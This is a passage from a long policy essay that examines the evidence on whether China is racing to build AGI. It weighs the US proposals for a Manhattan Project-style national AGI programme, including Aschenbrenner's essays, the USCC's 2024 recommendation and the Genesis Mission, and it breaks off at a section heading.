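# Is China racing to AGI? The evidence, and what it means for proposals for a US national AGI project

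## AGI, national projects and the US–China contest: the background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Since 2024 several American groups have proposed that the US government build AGI, or direct the companies trying to build it, through one national programme. People usually call such a programme a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. Supporters usually argue that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first, and that whoever does so will gain an advantage that others may never make up.

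That reason conflates intent, which is what Chinese leaders and companies are trying to achieve, with capability, which is what they could achieve, and how soon, if they tried. A country can have either without the other, for example if it wants AGI but lacks the chips, and the evidence for each is different. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, held a debate over whether China was racing to AGI and deliberately limited it to intent.

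### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition. ChinaTalk used the term for systems that surpass people "across essentially all relevant cognitive domains". Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, a much lower threshold. The standard Chinese translation of AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which describes even an ordinary chatbot. Superintelligence, a much stronger concept, means AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

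A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time, so a model doesn't keep the label for long. US officials also use the term more narrowly, in a mid-2026 executive order covering "frontier models" that pass a threshold of skill in cyber operations (The Washington Times, 2026). An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, though their models trail the most advanced American ones. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) puts the gap at about half a year.

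Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and these rules are what "export controls" means in this debate. Compute is the one major ingredient of AI that a government can physically withhold. Distillation gets around some of the restriction: a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so picks up part of the stronger model's ability without paying for all the compute behind it. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) relays accusations that three Chinese labs, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, have done this on a large scale. (The USCC is the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and which in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI.)

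Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through the economy, public services and the military. A government can spend heavily on diffusion with little interest in building a stronger model, so a large Chinese AI budget does not by itself show whether China is racing to AGI.

### Why the Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium research could lead to a new type of bomb and hinting that Germany was already interested. The US Army took over the American bomb programme in 1942. In three years it spent about $2 billion, employed some 130,000 people at the peak, and built secret towns at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. It did not tell most of the workers what they were making. The first bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

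Advocates of an AGI megaproject, meaning a programme the government funds or directs, take four things from this history: one goal, public money, secrecy and a feared rival. The rival matters most, because it is hard to imagine Roosevelt putting $2 billion of wartime money into unproven physics without the fear of Germany, or Congress paying for a crash programme on AGI without the fear of China.

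The comparison with the Manhattan Project only partly fits AI. A test could show whether an atomic bomb worked, but experts could argue for years about whether a given system is AGI. And while no company was building an atomic bomb on its own in 1942, American companies already invest heavily in AI. ChinaTalk's comparison of spending on computing infrastructure gives figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Google that add up to about $206 billion for 2024 alone. A US AGI project would therefore have to redirect or absorb an existing effort instead of creating one as the Army did.

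Federal policy already uses the language of rivalry. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that set up a Department of Energy programme for AI in science, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. But a race for dominance in a technology need not be a race to AGI, because a country can win or lose it on chips, robots or sales.

### Who makes AI policy in China

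China has two parallel hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state, and the Party outranks the state. The Politburo, a body of senior leaders at the top of the Party, sets direction and leaves technical rules to others. Xi Jinping heads both the Politburo and the smaller Standing Committee within it. Party commissions oversee particular subjects. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* identifies the Central Science and Technology Commission, chaired by Standing Committee member Ding Xuexiang, as the top body devoted to science policy. On the state side, the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans.

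Chinese ministries and agencies write almost all of the country's rules on AI. After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, Sheehan mapped these bodies in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* to work out whom US officials should meet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It makes companies register and test their models before release, and for most of its history it has focused mainly on political content. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, took on the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared. The leadership never announced that role, and Sheehan is unsure how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large research projects, while the Ministry of Industry and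 Information Technology handles industrial uses and technical standards.

The map shows no equivalent of General Groves and no office assigned to AGI. This is weak evidence about priorities, because Sheehan describes parts of the map as informed speculation, and an outsider's map would not show a secret programme.

Provinces and cities carry out much of the central government's policy, using their own budgets and plans. Some have launched initiatives that explicitly name AGI. ChinaTalk lists examples in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, and the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, dates the first such local efforts to 2020.

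### From binding targets to signals

Much of the argument about China's intentions is an argument about documents, and Chinese documents differ a great deal in force.

| Document | Who issues it | Force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | Legislature, State Council, CAC, ministries | Binding, with penalties | CAC rules on generative AI |
| Five-year plan | Party Central Committee, then the legislature | Some targets binding, others only expected | 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–30 |
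| Development plan or "opinions" | State Council | Steers ministries and provinces, which fill in the detail | New Generation AI Development Plan (2017); AI+ (2025) |
| Local or ministry plan | Provinces, cities, ministries | Guides that body's own money and staff | Shanghai's plan for 2026–30 |
| Speech, meeting summary, state-media article | Leaders, Politburo, Party newspapers | Signal | Politburo remarks on AGI, spring 2023 |

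The rank of the body that issues a policy document matters, as well as the type of document. Four agencies jointly issued China's 2016 plan for the AI industry, according to a list of AI plans compiled by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A year later, the State Council itself issued the next plan on the list, signalling to every ministry and province that AI had become a higher priority.

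The five-year plan shows how China's leaders pass their aims down to lower levels of government. The Party's Central Committee approved a "Proposal" in October 2025, a long list of priorities that CSET notes often have little to do with one another. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved a more detailed outline in March 2026. Ministries, provinces and cities write their own plans under it. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the plan's main indicators also help shape officials' performance targets, so they can affect promotions.

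Even so, Chinese planning is less prescriptive than Soviet planning was. In 2006 the government changed its word for "plan" from *jihua* to *guihua*, which Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* interprets as a move from prescription to guidance. Planners also distinguish binding targets from those they only expect to meet, which English versions label "indicative" or "projected". For example, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils socio-economic development targets for 2026-30* (2026) lists a "projected" target for core digital industries to exceed 20% of the city's economy by 2030.

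Beijing's directives are clear more often than its reputation suggests. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang (2023) used software to search 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017 for 184 telltale words. Directives heavy in words like "explore", "gradually" and "relevant organs" count as grey, meaning that officials cannot tell from them exactly what is allowed. Black directives clearly endorse something and red ones forbid it. Of the whole set, 23% were grey, 20% black and 14% red, and the rest were routine paperwork.

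AI is an exception, because it falls under "new industries", where 59% of directives were grey, the highest share of any policy area. Among document types, 37% of "opinions" and similar papers were grey, compared with 5% of laws and regulations. The State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025 is one of these "opinions". Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* translates its full title as "Opinions on Deeply Implementing the 'Artificial Intelligence Plus' Action". The 59% figure is tentative because it is based on 22 documents, all published before ChatGPT's release. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extends the collection to March 2023 and uses a finer scale, from "you must" to "you may or may not".

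Loosely worded policy can still have nationwide effects in China. Ang recounts that the number of rural collective enterprises jumped across the country after the State Council clearly endorsed them in 1984. When China's leadership published "guiding opinions" on fossil fuels in April 2026, Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, noted that they were not strictly binding but carried the authority of the two highest bodies in the political system. A local official who reads that the State Council "supports" something will know to fund it in next year's budget, but the same word in a ministry's call for research proposals may have little effect.

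### The companies

Companies, most of them private, build China's leading models. The main ones are:

- **DeepSeek**, which Liang Wenfeng runs and the investment firm High-Flyer, its parent, pays for.
- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud company, developer of the Qwen models.
- **Moonshot AI**, Yang Zhilin's start-up, developer of the Kimi models.
- **Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu, a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University and has money from state-led funds.
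- **MiniMax**, a Shanghai start-up under Yan Junjie.
- **ByteDance**, the company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao.
- **Tencent**, owner of the messaging app WeChat, which develops models and invests in other labs.
- **Baidu**, the search company, whose Ernie was among the first Chinese answers to ChatGPT.
- **Huawei**, which matters mostly for its chips, the main domestic alternative to those of the American company Nvidia.

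### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

The term "super intelligence" in US government documents can also mislead readers, because it may now just mean AI. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would start calling AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order for federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

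Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that "super intelligence" was already a term of art, and the order uses it to mean something else. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the definition, under which SI means whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. The law counts any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include a spam filter.

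The order did not change the law either. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's reading of the order, stresses that statutes keep the term "artificial intelligence" and that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. California's governor has ordered state agencies to go on using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, has predicted that Congress will keep "SI" for models at or near real superintelligence, in which case Congress and the executive branch would use the same abbreviation for different things.

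The US Department of Energy recently announced Genesis Mission awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". The programme is about AI for science, but a reader in Beijing who took the phrase at face value would conclude that Washington already had a superintelligence programme. Spelling helps a little to tell the two apart, since the industry generally writes "superintelligence" as one word and federal agencies write it as two, with capitals. Americans run the same risk of misreading whenever they see *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general artificial intelligence") in a Chinese plan.

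Trump told the UN, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026), which takes the quotation from Fox News. He could have meant machines far beyond human ability or the AI industry as a whole, and because he was speaking, there are no capital letters to help show which. He also claimed that the US has a large lead over China, which fits poorly with the case for an emergency programme.

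The case for a US project depends on China being a determined rival that is close enough to reach AGI first. But Beijing may care less about AGI than Americans suppose, or Chinese labs may be further behind than they look. China could also be more committed to AGI, or closer to it, than people in Washington realize. Any of these possibilities could change the case for a US project.

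## The US proposals and the argument they share

The argument for a US project reached a wide audience in June 2024 through Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that April. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", reasoning that OpenAI's models had advanced in four years from roughly a preschooler's ability to a smart high-school student's. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after and to give the first country that had it a "decisive economic and military advantage". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes his view that "the free world's very survival" is at stake and reports that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

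Aschenbrenner expected Washington to bring the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, and points out that three pages earlier Aschenbrenner had written that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry. "Nationalisation" may be too strong, since Aschenbrenner's essay also allows for something like the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, in which the company stays private and the government sets the terms as its main customer.

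Aschenbrenner made the exception mainly because of security. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, because a successful theft may leave no public trace. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project, describes every frontier lab in the US as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" already.

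Aschenbrenner wrote that if the Chinese Communist Party recognised the importance of AGI, China could still compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the US and by stealing the algorithms. He didn't write that China was already racing, so finding no sign of a Chinese AGI programme in 2024 doesn't refute him.

### The commission's recommendation

The idea got official backing in November 2024, when the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress set up and pay for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Of the report's 32 recommendations, the commissioners listed this one first among the ten they considered most important. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report, though Congress is free to ignore it.

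The recommendation is a few sentences long and asks for two things. Congress would give the executive branch funding and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, and a company is unlikely to build a giant data centre if its funding is promised for only one year. The defence secretary would also give a "DX rating" to items that AI developers need. DX is the highest priority in the system the US uses to allocate industrial goods for defence. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so a maker of chips or electrical transformers would have to serve the AGI project before its other customers.

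The commissioners didn't name a sum, a deadline or an agency to run the programme, and the recommendation doesn't address how to keep an AGI under control. Their definition of AGI also sets two different standards. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard by matching an ordinary person, while the second is close to superintelligence. If Congress funded the project on these terms, nobody could say for certain when it had succeeded.

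### What the commission knew about China

The recommendation comes from USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter with more than twenty pages on AI. Much of the chapter is useful, but very little of it concerns AGI.

The commissioners' account of China's intentions begins in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat the top Chinese player at Go, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the State Council issued its plan to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and application by 2030. After ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry again, Premier Li Qiang announced the "AI+" initiative in 2024, a diffusion policy meant to work digital technology into the rest of the economy. The commissioners also recall Project 596, the national programme that gave China the atomic bomb in 1964. This evidence shows that China's leaders want to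 lead in AI and that an earlier generation of them ran their own Manhattan Project, but it doesn't show that China is running one for AGI.

The military evidence has the same limit, because an army can want the kinds of AI it covers without being interested in AGI. The chapter draws on a count of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, of which 119 appeared to involve AI. Of those 119, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance systems, and 16% for maintenance and logistics.

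On capability, most of the evidence favoured the United States:

- **Chips.** Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and the commissioners thought China unlikely to catch up at scale on its own with current technology.
- **Models.** Engineers and industry insiders told the *New York Times* that Chinese companies trailed by at least a year. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said at least two. Some analysts did think that by June 2024 the best models from Baidu and Zhipu had come close to GPT-4 on certain measures.
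- **Researchers.** In 2022, 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the US and 12% in China, though China's share had been under 3% in 2019.
- **Censorship.** Chinese developers had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that a model gave politically "safe" answers, which the commissioners thought could hold the models back.

So the commission recommended a race against a country that, by the commission's own evidence, was behind. This can be reasonable, since a country that is ahead may well want to protect its lead. But it is a weaker reason to treat the matter as an emergency than Roosevelt had in 1942, when he feared that Germany might already be ahead.

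### Lovely's criticism and the commissioners' defence

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about the politics of AI, called the evidence "threadbare" on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in the passages recommending that the US race to build it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had made a much stronger claim, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", according to ThePrint's version of the story. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

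Lovely also looked at the State Council's 2017 plan and found ordinary industrial policy. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, roughly in line with market forecasts. A government that expected machines to take over most intellectual work would presumably have set a higher target. He also listed technical mistakes in the chapter, which refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company.

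The mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the draft, but they have no bearing on what China is doing. The 2017 plan is also weak evidence either way, because a leadership that changed its mind after ChatGPT would not have rewritten it. Lovely was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing. His better argument is that a commission with professional staff and access to classified briefings should have been able to find some evidence that China was racing, and its failure to find any is informative.

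It is less informative than he suggests, because the commission may hardly have looked. The commission based the chapter partly on a February 2024 hearing about emerging technologies in general. The letter accompanying the report gives examples of subjects on which officials and experts briefed the commissioners. These include Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI. The commission may have put something in a classified annex, but on the public record Lovely was right that the commissioners had not supported Helberg's claim.

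Two of them later defended the idea without appealing to secret evidence. Early in 2025, Axios interviewed Michael Kuiken, who had first proposed it to his colleagues, and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair. DeepSeek's new models had just startled Washington, and the interviewer asked whether they had made the matter more urgent. Kuiken replied that the US should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

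Kuiken proposed a presumption that needs no evidence about China, whereas Helberg made a factual claim that evidence could confirm or refute. Defence planners often reason as Kuiken did, preparing for what a rival could do because they can't be sure what it intends. But the same presumption would also justify better intelligence, tighter security at the labs or stricter export controls, as well as a crash programme in any technology where a surprise might do harm. Justifying an AGI project in particular requires some idea of what it would cost and what it would risk, and the commission gave no idea of either.

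When Axios asked about the risk that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks and said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer didn't address whether anyone could control AGI.

He also described a project more modest than its name suggests. It would consist of contracts with AI companies, and the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Kuiken compared this with the Manhattan and Apollo programmes, which did rely on contractors. DuPont, for example, built the Hanford reactors, but the Army told it what to build. In the Reuters story, Helberg's example of public–private partnership was faster permits for data centres.

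### What happened to the recommendation

The commission has not publicly repeated its call for an AGI project. None of the public items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) recommends one, but an item on "advanced technology competition" with China is in a classified annex and could do so.

Quantum computing replaced AGI as the headline initiative, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with it. The commissioners asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. They wrote that, for this recommendation, they presumed China was racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken reasoned the same way about AGI, but here the commissioners openly labelled the premise as a presumption. The 2024 report did not,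 which left it more open to Lovely's criticism.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's summary of the report's 30 recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI project. The commission wants independent security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure, and wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that their sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity that the US needs. Kuiken, by then vice chair, had told an interviewer in August that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese report on a Reuters story.

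Some of the commission's own research is now in tension with the 2024 proposal. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a senior analyst on its staff, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasts it with China's "general AI", which has more to do with factory productivity and tools for particular industries. The paper describes a "fundamentally different theory of how AI leadership is won", in which the country that uses AI most widely wins. It leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has adopted it because US export controls left it short of chips. If the shortage is the reason, the strategy could change once China has enough chips.

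### The government's own programmes

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI that the US government has started. President Trump's order of November 2025 calls for a national effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and by July 2026 the government had committed over $5 billion. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and apply them to problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. But it does not name China or set AGI as a goal. The Army spent $2 billion on the bomb, equivalent to more than $30 billion today, so the Genesis Mission's funding is also much smaller.

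The Super Intelligence Force followed in October 2026. Its name is not evidence that it aims at superintelligence, because the government now uses that term for AI in general. If the force is meant to help federal agencies use AI, justifying it would not require any claim about a Chinese race to AGI, but if it is meant to build AGI, it would need much the same argument as the commission did.

### The shared argument

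Aschenbrenner and the commission differ in detail, but the case for an AGI megaproject comes down to five premises:

1. China intends to reach AGI first.
2. China could do so.
3. The country that arrives first gains lasting dominance.
4. Private US companies will not secure the lead on their own.
5. A national project would secure it, at an acceptable risk.

If the first two claims are true, China has a real chance of winning, and if the third is true, that would be a disaster. The fourth and fifth are reasons for the response to be a government project. Each claim is a matter of degree, so doubts about several of them together weaken the argument even if no single doubt defeats it.

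| Premise | *Situational Awareness* | The USCC in 2024 | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent | Needs it to become true in time | Needs it, or a presumption in its place | Does not need it |
| 2. Capability | Needs it; relies heavily on theft | Needs it; own evidence mostly shows a US lead | Needs only some competition in science and technology |
| 3. Lasting dominance | Needs it; argues for it at length | Needs it; asserts it | Does not need it |
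| 4. Companies are not enough | Needs it, mainly because of security | Needs it; gives little argument | Needs only that companies would neglect some public science |
| 5. The project would work | Needs it | Needs it; barely discusses the risk | Needs it for a much less risky project |

The Genesis Mission could be worth funding even if the Chinese government had no interest in AGI. Its existence is therefore weak evidence that the US government accepts the commission's argument, even though both refer to the Manhattan Project by name.

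The argument depends heavily on premise 3. The commissioners wrote that a lead in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will tip the balance of power, but they never explained why AGI is one of those. Aschenbrenner tried to explain it. He used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how a technological lead can make a war one-sided, and argued that superintelligence would open up a much larger lead very quickly. The atomic bomb is an awkward precedent, since the American monopoly lasted only four years. His argument depends on superintelligence speeding up research so much that nobody could catch up in that time.

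Premise 4 looks different now than in 2024, at least on funding. Four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital investment in 2025, according to figures Luong cites, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. (Another estimate puts the Chinese total at up to $98 billion.) It is hard to argue that the American effort is short of funds when four companies spend about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in a year. Aschenbrenner expected this, which is one reason his case depends on security. Companies that compete for customers and staff may never protect their work well enough to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

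But theft also weakens premise 5. If Chinese spies are already inside the labs, a faster American project would give them more to steal. The project would have to fix security before it sped up research, and nothing in the commission's plan of contracts and priority orders would fix it. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, did ask for labs with the kind of security that protects the B-21 bomber.

The argument might hold without Premise 1 if a Chinese company reached AGI while trying to win customers and the state then took control of the result. A government can also want AGI without wanting it *first*. If it were content to copy the leader a year later, it would still fund many of the same laboratories and buy many of the same chips, and from Washington it could look a lot like a government that was racing.

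## What would count as China racing to AGI

Racing to AGI means making early arrival a goal in itself and giving up other things, such as money, safety or wide use, to get there sooner. What a government will give up is better evidence of how much it cares about arriving early than what it says, because any government can say that it wants the best AI in the world.

The usual reason for caring about a race to AGI is Aschenbrenner's belief that even a small lead could become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". Someone who believes it has reason to sacrifice almost anything to gain a few months, unlike someone who expects followers to catch up. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) finds the more relaxed attitude common in China. For example, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as chief AI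 scientist, argues that Chinese teams can quickly copy an approach once someone has shown that it works.

A country can also race without believing that the winner will dominate the others. The United States raced to the Moon mostly for prestige, not because it expected the first country to land there to rule the rest. So the absence of talk in Beijing about dominance through AGI is evidence that China isn't racing, but it isn't conclusive.

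### Four things that look like racing

A country may simply want to lead in AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats this remark as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But officials could follow that instruction without aiming for AGI, and the same is true of Washington's talk of dominance. The Jamestown article also argues that Beijing pursues frontier research and wide use together, each supporting the other. Even if this is right, it falls short of racing, because Beijing has not given up either for the other.

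Governments also fund AGI research without urgency, as they have funded fusion for decades. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had state backing since 2020, and its director, Song-Chun Zhu, rejects the idea that AGI depends mainly on big data and big compute. His best-known project is Tong Tong, a simulated child placed first in a small room with toys and later in a simulated kindergarten. ChinaTalk also describes how the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round that also covered the metaverse. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

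CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* provides the best evidence that someone in the Chinese state wants to reach AGI early. It describes Chinese scholars as working under a mandate to achieve a "first mover advantage". The underlying study examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, which can show what scientists are working on but not what the government would sacrifice to get results sooner.

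Companies competing for customers would rush out new models even if none of them believed in AGI. The pursuit of profit and the pursuit of AGI can be hard to separate. When Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to computing infrastructure, its chief executive said that AGI was the ultimate goal and that it would create the world's largest industry, since wages make up half of global GDP.

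Finally, a country may be catching up so that it doesn't depend on a rival. This motive is easier to distinguish from racing to AGI, because the two call for different policies. Chan points out that a government sprinting towards AGI would quickly have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get. Beijing instead tried to balance imports against support for its own chipmakers, accepting some delay for the sake of independence. This is good evidence against a sprint but weaker evidence against a longer race, because a government that expected AGI in 2040 might sensibly build its own chip industry first.

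### Who would be racing

ChinaTalk concluded that the question "Is China racing to AGI?" is flawed because it treats China as a single actor. At least four kinds of actor could race, and each would give up different things to do so.

The top leadership could sacrifice the most, because only it could order ministries, provinces and companies to put AGI ahead of growth, jobs or political control. A ministry can redirect its own grants, but other agencies may work against it. Baidu, for example, showed a first version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules and grant a licence. Provinces and cities mostly compete with each other for investment. A company can give up revenue by using its chips to train its next model rather than to serve customers.

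A start-up in Hangzhou can therefore be racing to AGI even if the Politburo is not. The case for a US megaproject depends mostly on whether China's leaders are racing, because only they could turn scattered efforts into a national one. Companies still matter, because the state could take over whatever they build.

### Five tests

These tests are for the leadership, and each describes something that outsiders could in principle observe.

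| Test | What would meet it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Leaders set a year for reaching AGI and hold officials to it | A target year for how many businesses use AI |
| Pooled compute | One programme takes over chips from companies and regions to train its models | A national plan for where to build data centres |
| Merged labs | The state combines rival labs or moves their best people into its own project | Grants, state shareholdings, meetings with founders |
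| Secrecy | The state stops leading researchers from publishing and labs from releasing their models | Companies guarding their own trade secrets |
| Diverted money | Spending on diffusion falls so that spending on frontier training can rise | Both rise together |

China's many AI deadlines are for adoption. The State Council's AI+ policy runs to 2035 and covers virtually every industry. In July 2025, the consultancy Sinolytics wrote in *Chasing artificial general intelligence* that China had not officially made AGI a national goal, let alone set a date for it.

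Central planning of compute differs from pooling it. Under the five-year plan for 2026–30, officials are supposed to coordinate where computing infrastructure goes, which DigiChina's *Forum* explains as an attempt to stop local governments from wasting money on unneeded data centres. In February 2026, Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent.

A chip shortage doesn't fully explain why China didn't pool its new AI chips into large clusters in 2024. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million that year, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they ended up in small clusters, many of which were underused. However, even a determined government would have found it difficult to combine chips of different makes that belonged to different companies.

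The Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, but spread it across chips, data, robots, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft.

Some of these tests would expose a secret programme better than others. Leaders can hide a deadline in a classified document. Pooled compute is harder to hide, because 100,000 advanced chips use as much electricity as a small city and their previous owners would lose the use of them. Chan also argues that a government with a secret AGI programme would probably stop the founders of its AI companies from talking about AGI in public. This is less convincing, since a sudden silence would attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the Americans were probably building an atomic bomb.

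### Why counting mentions of AGI doesn't work

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so counting its uses in Chinese documents would be a simpler test, but an unreliable one. Experts disagree about which it normally means, even within CSET.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of its China specialists, say the Chinese term for AGI is not really ambiguous. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they trace the term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as "AGI". Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

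CSET's translators disagree. They chose "general purpose AI" in their English version of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with the Beijing institute's director. Their note explains that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. That choice fits the interview poorly, because Zhu says general AI must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values, which goes well beyond a versatile chatbot. But in CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and two colleagues themselves rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and wrote about "general AI" instead.

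A term's origin doesn't settle what officials mean by it 20 years later, and neither do official explanations. After the Politburo used the phrase in 2023, *People's Daily* explained that general AI differs from specialised AI, which can do only specific tasks. Chan and ChinaTalk both take this as a sign that the leaders meant something modest. But in the passage Chan quotes, the newspaper also says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and generalises as people do. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, defined the term by universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. Some leaders may not have had a precise meaning in mind.

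A count of AGI mentions can therefore be too high. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* dates China's announced intent to build AGI to the State Council's 2017 plan, but Chan finds only one passing reference to AGI there, concerning mathematical models and theories. The Jamestown article treats an industry ministry notice about "general large models" as evidence on AGI, but the notice contrasts them with models for particular industries, and the term probably refers to ordinary language models.

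A count of mentions can also be too low. A search for the Chinese phrase would miss DeepSeek's founder, who used the English letters "AGI", and anyone who wrote "strong AI" or "superintelligence". It would also miss a leader who wanted AGI but called it AI.

The latest five-year plan has half a sentence about exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A post on the forum LessWrong reported this under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. One commenter replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that people would keep misunderstanding it in both directions.

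A better method is to replace the phrase with "large models" and check whether the document would fund or order anything different. Most of the local plans Chan describes would not. If a document also gave a standard for human-level ability, a date and a budget, how the phrase is translated would hardly matter.

### Three hard cases

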